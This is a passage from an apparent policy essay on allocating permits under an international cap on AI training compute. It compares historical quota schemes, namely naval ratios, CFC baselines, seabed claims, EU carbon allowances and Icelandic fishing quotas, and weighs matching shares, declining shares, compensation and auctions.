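Countries outside the treaty got no quota, but they could build what they liked at home. However, the five signatories promised not to sell or give them warships, and not to build them any ship above the treaty's size limits. A late entrant without large shipyards was therefore mostly unable to get a modern fleet.

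The treaty stopped the battleship race, but the navies began to compete in cruisers, whose number it didn't limit. Japan accepted the lower ratio partly because Tomosaburo Kato, its navy minister and chief delegate, overruled his own officers. He also obtained a ban on new fortifications on many Pacific islands. Dissenters in the Japanese navy began to challenge the arrangement openly in 1930. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it was leaving, and the treaty ended two years later. *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* gives the aim as ending the ratio system. The Press Association's *Naval Treaty Denounced* reports the ambassador as saying that Japan would discard half its navy if all three powers accepted the same maximum.

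Japan had by then conquered Manchuria and left the League of Nations, so it might well have abandoned a more generous treaty too. But the unequal ratio gave the treaty's opponents in Japan a grievance they could easily explain to the public.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Each industrialized country's limit was based on its own production and consumption in 1986. The original schedule froze use at that level in 1989, then lowered the limit to 80 percent of it from 1993 and 50 percent from 1998. A country that had used 100,000 tonnes in 1986 could still have used 50,000 a year from 1998, and one that had used 1,000 could have used 500.

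Article 2(6) of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* let some countries add the output of factories they had not yet finished to their 1986 figure. The country had to have started or contracted for the factory before September 16, 1987, the day negotiators adopted the protocol, and to have provided for it in national legislation before January 1, 1987. It also had to finish the factory by the end of 1990, and the addition couldn't raise its yearly consumption above 0.5 kilograms per person.

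Negotiators wrote this clause mainly for the Soviet Union, whose five-year plan included new plants. The clause let the Soviet Union, with about 280 million people, reach at most about 140,000 tonnes a year. The United States already used more than a kilogram per person, but it kept its higher level because the ceiling applied only to additions. The clause therefore protected investments in progress without letting any country use them to get ahead of the others.

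The original *Montreal Protocol* also gave small producers some help. Article 2(5) let countries that had made less than 25,000 tonnes in 1986 transfer production to one another, as long as their combined output stayed within their combined limits. For example, two countries with one small factory each could close the less efficient factory and move its production to the other.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could wait ten years before the cuts applied to them. Their baseline for CFCs was their average use in 1995 to 1997 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower, so a country below that ceiling was still limited by its own past use. China had about 1.2 billion people, so the ceiling would have allowed it 360,000 tonnes, more than the United States had used in 1986. Its baseline was instead its actual average of about 58,000 tonnes.

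China and India nevertheless stayed out at first. They joined in 1991 and 1992, after the other parties agreed to set up a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes.

The protocol's 1986 shares soon mattered much less than the original schedule implied. In 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC use in industrialized countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to the start of 1996. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* explains that the 1992 adjustments bound all parties. Cutting use by half leaves a country with a large baseline a much larger allowance than a country with a small one, but a limit of zero removes that difference.

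For a few years, companies could still profit from shrinking supplies. The US government gave firms CFC allowances based on their 1986 production and imports. Congress then taxed CFCs from 1990, initially at $1.37 a pound, partly to recover the extra profits. A training cap would probably not fall to zero, so the conflict over shares and the profits would not end on their own.

### Claims on the deep seabed

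Lumps containing manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt, called polymetallic nodules, cover parts of the deep ocean floor. A United Nations resolution reaffirms that the seabed beyond national waters is "the common heritage of mankind". But by the early 1980s, several governments and mining companies had already spent heavily on exploring it. They wanted protection before they would accept an international authority with power over their claims.

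Under Resolution II, which governments adopted in 1982 together with the Convention on the Law of the Sea, an applicant for pioneer investor status had to have spent at least $30 million on exploration and related work before January 1, 1983, including at least a tenth of that on surveying the area it wanted. The same sum and date appear in an amendment from Belgium, Italy, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany, published by the United Nations. Developing countries got two more years to reach the threshold.

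A qualifying investor received the exclusive right to explore one site of at most 150,000 square kilometers, and had to give up half of it in stages over eight years. Qualifying required a serious investment, but an investor that had spent $300 million got no larger site than one that had spent $30 million.

The rules also set aside areas for latecomers. Each applicant had to propose two areas of equal estimated value, and the international commission chose which one to reserve for developing countries and the authority's own mining company. An applicant that proposed unequal areas risked losing the better one. Under the closing paragraphs of the United Nations text, pioneers also had to train personnel and, later, transfer technology. In return, the new authority had to honor their rights.

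Poorer countries considered the protection of early investments generous. In a United Nations meeting record, Madagascar's delegate called it "a great concession" by the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries. The United States voted against the convention anyway. It objected to other parts of the mining rules, including limits on production and mandatory transfers of technology, which protecting its companies' exploration spending didn't fix. Britain and West Germany also declined to sign. After governments rewrote much of the mining regime in 1994, Britain and Germany joined, but the United States did not.

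The pioneers kept their sites. India registered first, in 1987, followed by France, Japan and the Soviet Union. By 1994 China, South Korea and a consortium of mostly Eastern European states had registered too. In 2001 and 2002 the pioneers received 15-year exploration contracts, which the authority later extended. Forty years after the resolution, nobody was mining the international seabed commercially, so the rules for dividing production remained untested.

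A seabed site is easier to protect than a share of training. Nodules grow by millimeters in a million years, and one company's survey keeps its value when another company explores elsewhere, whereas training permits all come out of one total. But the resolution shows that a treaty can recognize early spending without making the reward proportional to it. A rule for chips might, for example, give the same number of permits to every owner that had spent a certain amount by a certain date.

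### Carbon allowances in Europe

The European Union began limiting emissions from power plants and heavy industry in 2005. A company had to surrender one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emitted, and could buy or sell allowances. Governments had to give away at least 95 percent of the allowances in the first phase, from 2005 to 2007, and at least 90 percent in the second, from 2008 to 2012. Most governments gave them to existing plants based largely on past emissions.

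Electricity companies made large profits from free allowances. Suppose a coal plant emits one tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and gets all its allowances for free. If an allowance sells for €20, the company gives up €20 whenever it uses one instead of selling it, so running the plant is worthwhile only if the electricity price covers that €20 as well as the coal. If the market price rises by €16 per megawatt-hour as a result, the company earns an extra €16 million on a million megawatt-hours, even though its allowances were free.

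In *CO2 cost pass-through and windfall profits in the power sector* (2006), Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen estimated that power companies in Germany and the Netherlands passed 60 to 100 percent of the allowance price on to customers. A 2008 study by the consultancy Point Carbon for the environmental group WWF put the likely windfall in the second phase at €23 billion to €71 billion in five countries. The range is wide because the windfall depends on the allowance price and on how much of it companies pass on.

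New plants could also get free allowances, from reserves that governments set aside. Some governments gave new coal plants more allowances than new gas plants because coal plants emit more, which weakened the incentive to build cleaner plants. Germany promised new plants favorable allocations for 14 years in its first plan, but the European Commission refused to let it carry the promise into the second phase. A government that promises a company more permits than it has the authority to give would face a similar problem.

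From 2013 most electricity companies had to buy their allowances at auction, although several poorer member states could continue to give some away. Manufacturers still received many for free, but regulators now multiplied a plant's past output by a benchmark for each product, based on the average emissions of the most efficient tenth of plants. Suppose the benchmark for a product is 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne. A plant that makes a million tonnes of it a year and emits a million tonnes of carbon dioxide would get up to 800,000 free allowances and have to buy the rest.

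The benchmark stopped rewarding dirty plants but still favored companies that had produced a lot in the past. A 2023 law phases out free allowances by 2034 for sectors such as steel and cement, replacing them with a charge on the carbon in imports.

A benchmark for AI would be much harder to design, because regulators have no unit for comparing trained models as they do for cement, which they can measure in tonnes. If they measured output by the amount of computation, they would reward waste again.

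### Cod in Iceland

Iceland introduced individual quotas for cod and several other species in 1984, after years of overfishing. Each vessel's share depended mainly on its catch between November 1980 and October 1983. A 1990 law made the shares permanent and fully tradable. The government sets the total catch each year, and a vessel's limit is its share of that total, just as a chip owner's limit would be its matching share of a training cap. A vessel with 1 percent of the quota may land 2,000 tonnes if the total is 200,000.

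The 1990 law also declares the fish stocks the common property of the nation. But someone who wanted to start fishing for cod usually had to buy or rent quota from an existing holder, who had received it for free.

Erlingur Sveinn Haraldsson and Örn Snævar Sveinsson objected to this. According to IceNews, they fished without a quota after the authorities rejected their applications for one. Iceland's Supreme Court ruled against them, so they complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a treaty on civil and political rights. The committee found discrimination in commercial fishing quotas in views adopted on October 24, 2007, according to its follow-up record (Human Rights Committee, 2008).

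The Committee accepted that Iceland could limit fishing and that basing the first quotas on past catches might have been reasonable as a temporary measure. But it objected that the 1990 law had turned a right to use a public resource into something close to private property. Holders who stopped fishing could sell or rent out their quota instead of returning it to the state to be redistributed under fair criteria. Several members dissented, but most thought Iceland had not shown that protecting the fish required permanently favoring the original holders.

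The Committee asked Iceland to compensate the two men and review its system. The Committee's views are not legally binding, and Iceland paid no compensation. Iceland has kept the permanent shares, though it has since opened a small summer fishery to boats without quota, and it charges quota holders a fee, which parliament raised in 2025.

The decision concerned individuals and their own government, so a country without chips couldn't rely on it against the United States. But if a government gave AI companies permanent, tradable training permits for free and refused one to a domestic researcher, the researcher might bring a similar complaint.

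### Did it get the large holders to join?

Basing limits on existing holdings helped bring the most important parties into the Washington Naval Treaty and the Montreal Protocol. Britain and the United States could accept parity at sea, and the large CFC producers could accept cuts from their past use. But negotiators also had to offer concessions beyond the baselines. Japan got the ban on fortifications, the Soviet Union got the clause on unfinished factories, and China and India waited for funding before joining.

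The seabed case shows that protecting a large holder's investments may not be enough to get it to sign. The United States cared more about how the authority would work than about whether its companies could keep their exploration sites. American officials might accept a generous share of a training cap but refuse the inspections needed to enforce it.

Europe and Iceland provide less evidence on this question, because companies there had to comply. Free allowances did weaken industry's opposition to the European system, but governments probably gave away more than they needed to. If electricity companies could pass most of the allowance price on to customers, a much smaller free allocation would have covered their losses.

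### Did the advantage fade?

Past users' advantage faded under the Montreal Protocol because the limit fell to zero, and in Europe's carbon market because governments rewrote the allocation rules for each phase. Reformers in Europe could also point out that electricity customers were paying billions of euros for allowances that companies had received for free. In Iceland, parliament made temporary fishing shares permanent only six years after they began.

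Sales make a permanent privilege especially hard to remove. Suppose a quota earns its holder $100,000 a year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a buyer might pay $2 million for it. The original holder leaves with that money, and the buyer earns only an ordinary return. If the government then abolishes the quota, the loss falls on the buyer, who got nothing for free. The economist Gordon Tullock called this problem the transitional gains trap in 1975. A five-year quota would sell for only about $430,000, so its buyer would have much less to lose from reform and would know from the start when the right would end.

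At the 1930 London naval conference, Japan obtained equality in submarines and about 70 percent of American strength in destroyers and light cruisers, but the ratio for battleships didn't change. The Washington treaty had no schedule for narrowing the gap, but it allowed any party to leave after 1936 with two years' notice. Japan gave that notice almost as soon as it could.

### Did users increase their activity to get more?

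Most of these baselines were already in the past when governments announced them. Hughes counted fleets as they stood when the conference opened, the Montreal negotiators used the previous year, and Iceland used catches from three years that had already ended. A fisher who learned of Iceland's rule in 1984 could not increase their 1982 cod catch, so only people who had guessed that a rule was coming could have gained a larger share by expanding early.

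Later rules in some of the same cases did give people a reason to expand. From 1985, Icelandic vessel owners could choose a limit on fishing days instead of a catch quota, and a good catch under that limit could earn them a larger quota later. The smallest boats were initially exempt from quotas, and their number grew quickly. A training treaty that exempted small clusters of chips, like the one proposed on the If Anyone Builds It website, might similarly encourage people to build many of them.

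*Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* set developing countries' baseline for methyl bromide, a pesticide, at their average use from 1995 to 1998. The parties met in December 1995, so three of the four years were still to come. In 2007 they again chose future years, 2009 and 2010, as developing countries' baseline for HCFCs, which had replaced many CFCs. Chinese production was growing quickly, but so was demand for air conditioners, so the totals alone can't show how much of the growth came from attempts to get a higher limit.

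European companies had the easier option of reporting high numbers. For the first phase, governments relied heavily on data that companies supplied themselves, and few companies had audited records. When regulators published verified emissions for 2005, they were about 4 percent below the number of allowances, and the allowance price fell by roughly half within days. Ellerman and Buchner (2008), in *Over-allocation or abatement?*, concluded that companies had received too many allowances but had also made some real cuts. Inspectors who counted chips themselves would avoid part of this problem.

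### Where chips differ most

None of the five cases involved equipment that wears out so quickly or a total that grows so fast.

| Case | Baseline | What latecomers could get | Life of the asset | Direction of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Fleets in November 1921 | No quota, but no limit either | At least 20 years | Fixed |
| CFCs | Use in 1986, plus some unfinished factories | Ten extra years, then money | Decades for a factory | Fell to zero |
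| Seabed | $30 million spent by January 1983 | Reserved sites | Nodules don't wear out | No single total |
| European carbon | Past emissions, later past output | Free allowances from a reserve | Decades for a plant | Falling |
| Icelandic cod | Catches from 1980 to 1983 | Quota to buy or rent | Fish stocks renew themselves | Set each year |
| AI chips | Holdings on the baseline date | Depends on the treaty | About five years, on a rough estimate | Stock of chips growing about 2.5-fold a year |

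The naval treaty let countries replace a capital ship 20 years after its completion, but barred most of them from starting replacements before November 1931. In the 1930 treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the powers agreed to postpone replacements until after 1936, with an exception for France and Italy. The main naval powers therefore spent the whole treaty period mostly with ships that were at least partly built when it was signed. They never spent long under a ratio based on ships they had since scrapped. Chip owners would be in that position after about five years, and a treaty as long as the naval one would last through about three generations of chips.

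Rapid growth would also weaken rules that worked well for slower-growing industries. Under Article 2(6), countries had a little over three years to finish their CFC factories. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the world's stock of chips would grow about 20-fold in that time, so even a narrow exception for data centers under construction could let in far more chips than existed on the baseline date. Averaging over three years, as Iceland did, would also help less. The last of three yearly counts would make up 64 percent of the total, compared with a third if the stock were constant, so owners would still benefit from last-minute purchases.

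A ceiling like the one in Article 2(6) could limit this. Suppose countries could count unfinished data centers only until their permits per person reached the world average. In the example with 100 permits, the United States already has about 19 times that average, so it would gain nothing. China could go from 15 permits to 17.

If states let the training cap grow, they could reduce a country's share without taking away any of its permits, an option that the naval powers and Iceland's cod fishers lacked. Suppose the United States holds 75 of 100 permits. If the cap rises to 200 and all the new permits go to other countries, the American share falls from 75 percent to 37.5 percent.

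## Matching share, temporary share or compensation

Even chip owners whose expectations count need a further argument for a matching share. Suppose a new highway ruins a filling station on the old road, a year after officials assured its owner that the old road would stay busy. The owner could fairly ask for money or for time to move, but hardly for a fixed percentage of all the gasoline ever sold along the new highway. A matching share would give chip owners something similar to that percentage.

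### What each remedy is worth

In the earlier example, a company owns 10,000 H100s, and the invented prices are $40,000 for a chip that may train models and $25,000 for one that may only run existing ones. Here we also assume that a chip earns the $15,000 difference evenly over three years of training, or $5,000 a year. If a cap gave the company no permits or other help, the company would lose $150 million.

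Under a cap at half of existing capacity, a matching share lets the company train with 5,000 chips, which is worth $25 million a year. After three years it has avoided $75 million of the loss. By then its original chips are no longer used for training, but the permits still bring in $25 million a year at the expense of late entrants.

Even the first three years could be too generous. Permission to train becomes more valuable when there is less of it, as European electricity companies found with free carbon allowances. If the premium rose from $15,000 to $30,000 a chip, 5,000 chips would earn the same total premium as all 10,000 did before the cap, so the company would have lost nothing.

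A share that declined over three years would give the company permits for 5,000 chips in the first year, about 3,300 in the second and about 1,700 in the third. At the original premium, that would save it $50 million. Late entrants would still bear the cost, but only for three years.

A government could instead pay the company for its lost value, up to the full $150 million, and give it no permits. Germany did something similar with its nuclear plants, whose permitted lives it shortened in 2011, a few months after extending them. The Federal Constitutional Court largely upheld the change in 2016, but ruled that the owners deserved compensation for some investments they had made because of the extension. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion, but the plants still closed.

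With two years' notice and no other help, the company could use its chips for two of their three training years and would lose $50 million. Notice helps most with future purchases, because owners can order fewer chips or sign shorter contracts. But it could start a rush to train large models before the deadline. If the world's chip stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it would grow about sixfold in those two years. States could prevent the rush by freezing total training on the day of the announcement, but then they would need a rule for dividing that total.

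| Remedy | Loss it makes up for | Who pays | What late entrants get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent matching share | Lost training on present chips, and later on chips not yet bought | Late entrants, every year | Permits for the few chips they have |
| Declining share | Lost training on present chips, and lost time to adapt | Late entrants, for a fixed period | A share that grows until it matches their population |
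| Payment for lost value | The fall in the value of present chips | Taxpayers in the country that encouraged the purchase | Their full population share at once |
| Advance notice alone | Purchases and contracts that owners can still avoid | Owners, for whatever the notice doesn't cover | Their full population share when the notice ends |

The last column assumes that a fair share is proportional to population. A different fair rule would change the late entrants' figures but not how the remedies compare. A permanent share is the only remedy here under which the allocation never comes to follow the fair rule.

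### From existing holdings to equal shares

A declining share mixes two allocations and gradually changes the mixture:

*share(t) = w(t) × holdings share + (1 − w(t)) × population share*

Here *w(t)* is the weight on existing holdings in year *t*. It starts at 1, so everyone begins with a matching share, and falls to 0.

The idea comes from a climate proposal called contraction and convergence, which the Global Commons Institute, a small British group founded by Aubrey Meyer, developed in the early 1990s. Under the proposal, the world's total emissions would fall to a safe level (contraction), and emissions rights per person would become equal by an agreed date (convergence). *C&C in Garnaut Report*, an extract from the economist Ross Garnaut's climate review for Australia, describes countries starting with entitlements equal to their current emissions. India promoted the approach, and official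 advisers in Germany and Britain discussed it favorably.

The two halves are separable. A training cap could converge without contracting, if states kept the total constant or let it grow.

In the illustrative figures, the United States has 75 percent of holdings and 4 percent of the population, China has 15 and 17 percent, and everyone else has 10 and 79 percent. A weight of 0.5 gives the United States 39.5 permits, China 16 and everyone else 44.5. The next table shows a five-year path in which the weight falls by 0.2 a year.

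| Year | Weight on holdings | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 60.8 | 15.4 | 23.8 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 46.6 | 15.8 | 37.6 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 32.4 | 16.2 | 51.4 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 18.2 | 16.6 | 65.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 17 | 79 |

On these figures, China gains only 0.4 permits a year while the United States loses 14.2, so China has little reason to care how long the transition takes. The bargaining over speed would mainly be between the United States and countries with few chips. But if China holds only 7 percent of the world's chips, as one reading of the evidence implies, it would gain 2 permits a year and have a reason to want a quick transition.

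The straight path is less gentle than it looks, because losing 14.2 permits a year takes 19 percent of the United States' allowance in the first year but 78 percent in the fifth. States could soften this by raising the cap. A rise of about 23 percent would leave the United States with 75 permits after the first year, but offsetting the fifth year's loss would require the cap to more than quadruple in a single year.

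A curved path can postpone the cuts. *Convergence formula*, the guide to an interactive emissions chart, gives both a linear rule and an exponential rule that starts slowly. The linear rule produces the numbers in the table if populations stay constant. Under the exponential rule at the chart's default setting, the United States would still hold about 66 permits after four years, compared with 18 under the linear rule. The guide presents this as a smoother transition with a more rapid drop later. The late drop is a serious weakness in a treaty, because the holder gets nearly the whole benefit first and then has a strong reason to reopen the agreement just before the steep cuts begin. Late entrants would be wise to insist on early cuts, even small ones.

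### How long does a chip train?

If the purpose is to protect chips that owners have already bought, protection should end when those chips would have stopped training anyway.

The rough figure of five years used so far probably overstates how quickly chips break. *How long can Big Tech’s AI bet really last?* (2025) quotes David Bader, a professor of data science, who says that about 9 percent of the graphics processors used for AI fail each year. If that rate stays constant, about 62 percent would still work after five years.

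But chips stop being used for training long before they break. Bader estimates that they are useful for training for 18 to 24 months, and then for running models for another five years. Experts interviewed for CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) estimated 18 months to three years for training large language models. Analysts writing for SiliconANGLE describe two years of training the largest models, then two of answering users in real time, and then two of work that can wait, such as processing documents overnight.

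These are expert judgments. Epoch AI measured something similar by looking up which chips developers used to train the ten largest models of each period. For the five designs from Nvidia's V100 onward that had dropped out of such training, the median time from the chip's release to the last large model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. The sample is small, and the time is counted from the design's release, so a company that bought its chips a year later got a year less from them. Even so, the result suggests that some experts expect chips to be retired earlier than they are.

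Company accounts use longer lives, because a chip can go on earning money after it is no longer used for training. Companies depreciate a chip, which means they spread its cost over the years they expect to use it. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) lists the periods that large buyers use for their servers. Alphabet generally uses six years, as does CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. Microsoft uses two to six, Amazon five or six, and Meta up to five and a half.

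On January 1, 2025, two of them changed their estimates of server life in opposite directions. Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI, in a filing quoted in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Meta raised its estimate for most of its servers to five and a half years, which increased its 2025 profit by about $2.6 billion. That was a small part of the $60.5 billion profit reported in Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom*, but it came from the new estimate, without any change in the chips.

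In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the big technology companies of making their profits look better in this way. He thought hardware had an economic life of two to three years, according to the National Law Review, and estimated that using shorter lives could reduce reported earnings by more than $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciated chips over four to six years because that was how long they saw them last. Another critic, quoted by Fortune (2025) that month, put the economic life at one or two years because Nvidia now releases new chips annually.

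The dispute continued a year later, when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on November 18, 2026, that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, replies that the fact that an old chip still works doesn't prove that the accounts are right or that the investment earned enough.

All of these lifetimes are short compared with a power station's. A coal plant can run for 40 years or more, so a 20-year transition might cover half its life. If chips train for two to four years, the same transition would cover five to ten generations of them. A share that declines over three years would fit most of the experts' estimates. A five-year share would outlast all five designs that Epoch AI measured, and a longer one would mainly protect future purchases.

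A company might answer that it signed a ten-year electricity contract and built a data center that will stand for decades. Both are as useful for running existing models as for training new ones, so the cap would strand them only if the business of running models also failed.

### What a chip can earn without training

Whether owners can recover their money from existing models is uncertain, and the evidence points both ways.

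Older chips can remain busy for years. In December, analysts cited by Fortune (2025) said that Google was running its own seven- and eight-year-old chips at full capacity, and that a large number of chips can substitute for the newest ones in inference. Even a chip that trains badly can be worth a lot. Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market, with roughly a tenth of the H100's power for training and a fifth for inference, according to Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*. Three Chinese companies ordered about a million of them for more than $12 billion, or over $12,000 each. An owner in Texas might not get that price, because the Chinese companies had few alternatives.

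In the pessimistic case, older chips lose their value quickly. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) notes that an H100 becomes nearly worthless once its power and cooling cost more than its inference earns, however long its owner planned to keep it. It also treats rental prices as a sign that demand for older chips was weaker than Nvidia claimed. New chips are also improving especially fast at inference. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Over that year, an unchanged chip therefore kept about 22 percent of its former share of agent capacity and 38 percent of its former share of computing power.

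A cap would push many chips out of training at once, and the extra supply could lower the rents that all chip owners earn. But developers who couldn't train larger models might run their existing ones longer on each question, which would use more chips. Nobody can know in advance which effect would be larger, which is a good reason to base any payment on rents observed after the cap.

The amount of compensation also depends on what "lost value" means. If the company with 10,000 chips claimed their book value two years after paying $400 million for them, it would get $267 million with a six-year accounting life and $133 million with a three-year one. A government that paid book value would therefore give more to companies that assumed longer chip lives. Rajgopal distinguishes a chip's original cost from its value in the owner's business, its price if sold, and the cost of buying the same computing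 power today. None of these alone measures the value a chip loses when its owner can no longer use it for training. Sale prices and rents give outsiders the best evidence of that loss, but the market for used AI chips is thin, and Rajgopal warns that shortages and gluts can distort it.

The loss shrinks quickly as a chip ages. On the figures above, a new chip loses $15,000, a two-year-old one loses $5,000, and a chip that has already moved to inference loses nothing directly. A matching share doesn't reflect this, because a three-year-old H100 counts for as much as a new one.

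### A date announced in advance

Any remedy based on holdings needs a baseline date. If states announced in January that inspectors would count chips in December, owners would have eleven months to buy more.

Companies have rushed to buy chips before when they expected new rules. Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* reports that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20 chips in the first three months of 2025, ahead of a possible American ban. Nikkei Asia gives a lower figure, but its sources say the buying was planned. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing in 2024 and asked for roughly a year's supply by the end of May. Several billion dollars' worth arrived before Washington required licenses in April. One Chinese executive said the whole industry had seen the restriction coming.

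Some of the orders would have come anyway, since the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had just increased demand for computing power. But governments do worry about stockpiling. In January 2026 Beijing reportedly told some companies to stop ordering Nvidia's H200 while it decided whether to allow the chip. The aim was to discourage a rush of orders before the decision, according to RTÉ's *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders*.

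Companies that stockpiled H20s wanted to use them, but a baseline date could make a chip worth buying even if it were never used. If each counted chip gave its owner permission to train worth $5,000 a year forever, that permission would be worth $100,000 at an interest rate of 5 percent, far more than the chip's $40,000 price. If the share were phased out over three years, the permission would be worth about $10,000. Adding the $25,000 that the chip could earn from running existing models gives $35,000, which is less than the chip's price, so nobody would buy one just to have it counted.

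Stockpiling also produces no permits. If every owner doubled its holdings, their shares would stay the same and the money would be wasted. If only American owners doubled theirs, from 75 units to 150, the American share would rise to about 86 percent, while China's would fall to 9 percent and everyone else's to 6 percent. Countries under export controls couldn't respond even if they had the money. An announced date would therefore favor whoever has the most money and the best access to chip factories.

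### A past date and the projects it misses

If states announce a cutoff date that has already passed, companies have no time to rush to buy chips. But such a date can also catch purchases that companies made in good faith. When the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023, it told Nvidia that the new rules applied immediately. Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu had already ordered more than $5 billion worth of chips for 2024, according to a report cited by Fortune (2023).

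Treaty negotiators could protect such buyers with a clause for projects under construction, like the Montreal Protocol's clause for unfinished factories. It would have to be narrow. At 2.5-fold annual growth, a clause that admitted all chips delivered within a year of the baseline date could add 150 chips for every 100 already counted, while a six-month limit would add about 58.

The clause should also ignore unpaid orders. In early 2025 Nvidia delivered fewer H20s than Chinese companies had asked for, and if orders earned permits, companies would have reason to order more chips than they need. Negotiators could count only chips that a buyer had irrevocably paid for before the notice date, much as the seabed rules required pioneer investors to prove their spending. This would be hard on some honest buyers with unpaid orders, but they could still cancel the orders or resell the chips.

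Even a narrow clause favors countries whose companies were building when negotiations began. A declining share limits that advantage to a few years, while a permanent share could let a company keep its advantage indefinitely because it paid a deposit shortly before the cutoff.

### Selling permits and paying for losses

An auction separates the decision about who may train from the one about who should be compensated, while a matching share settles both at once. States sell the permits to the highest bidders and pay owners who have a good claim. Nobody can get more permits by stockpiling chips beforehand.

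Bornstein and Bedi choose free allocation in their proposal for AI cap-and-trade. They would limit the power used for inference and leave training alone, because they fear that a limit on development would harm research, so their scheme would have to change considerably to serve as a training cap. They consider grandfathering, under which a company receives its past use multiplied by a factor below one, and prefer a benchmark. Each company *i* gets

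*A = O × B × C*

where *O* is the number of computing operations it performs, *B* is a standard amount of power per operation, and *C* is an assistance factor that a regulator can raise or lower, for example to penalize monopolistic conduct. If two companies each perform 100 units of computation and the benchmark is 1, both get 100 allowances. One that needs only 0.8 per unit can sell 20, while one that needs 1.25 has to buy 25.

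This rewards efficient hardware, but it also keeps much of what critics dislike about grandfathering, because a company that computes ten times as much as another gets ten times as many allowances. Bornstein and Bedi defend this by saying that it would be unfair to give OpenAI, with its hundreds of millions of users, the same number as a small company like Harvey AI. That argument is reasonable for services people already depend on, but weaker for training, since a cap on training leaves those services running.

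The formula also doesn't limit the total number of allowances. If every company doubled its computation while the benchmark stayed the same, the regulator would have to issue twice as many allowances. Under a training cap, the regulator would instead have to scale down everyone's allocation to fit. Companies would then have a reason to train more than they needed this year to claim a larger share next year, using extra electricity rather than stockpiling chips.

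Bornstein and Bedi reject auctions mainly because companies might move abroad to avoid paying, which they call AI leakage. A single country has to worry about this, but a treaty that covered nearly all large data centers would leave companies with few places to go, so the argument would apply mostly to countries that hadn't signed.

Their own model supplies a better argument for auctions. A company chooses how much computation *x* to use, given a running cost *a* and an allowance price *b* per unit. More computation improves its model, but with diminishing returns that depend on a number *k*. The best choice is

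*x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k + 1))*

The number of free allowances doesn't appear in this formula, so free allowances make the company richer without changing how much compute it uses. With *k* = 1, *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, the company uses half a unit whether it gets 0.8 free and sells 0.3 or gets 0.2 free and buys 0.3.

The model covers only one year and assumes a company can always afford the permits it wants. A start-up may not be able to, and an auction might leave most permits with a few giant companies. States could limit how many each bidder may buy or reserve some for late entrants. In the model, though, owners don't need free permits to keep training, so if they deserve something for a lost investment, states could compensate them with money instead.

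The source of that money determines which countries bear the cost. Suppose an auction of 100 permits raises $100 billion, which states divide by population, and governments owe chip owners $20 billion. If states take the $20 billion out before dividing the revenue, countries outside the United States and China lose $15.8 billion of their $79 billion share to pay for assurances that most of them never made. If each government instead pays its own companies from its own share and its taxes, those countries keep the full $79 billion.

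Compensation would still need a baseline date, and owners could argue about chips that arrived a week after it. But a mistake would affect only one payment, whereas a mistake in a permanent matching share would affect training in every later year.
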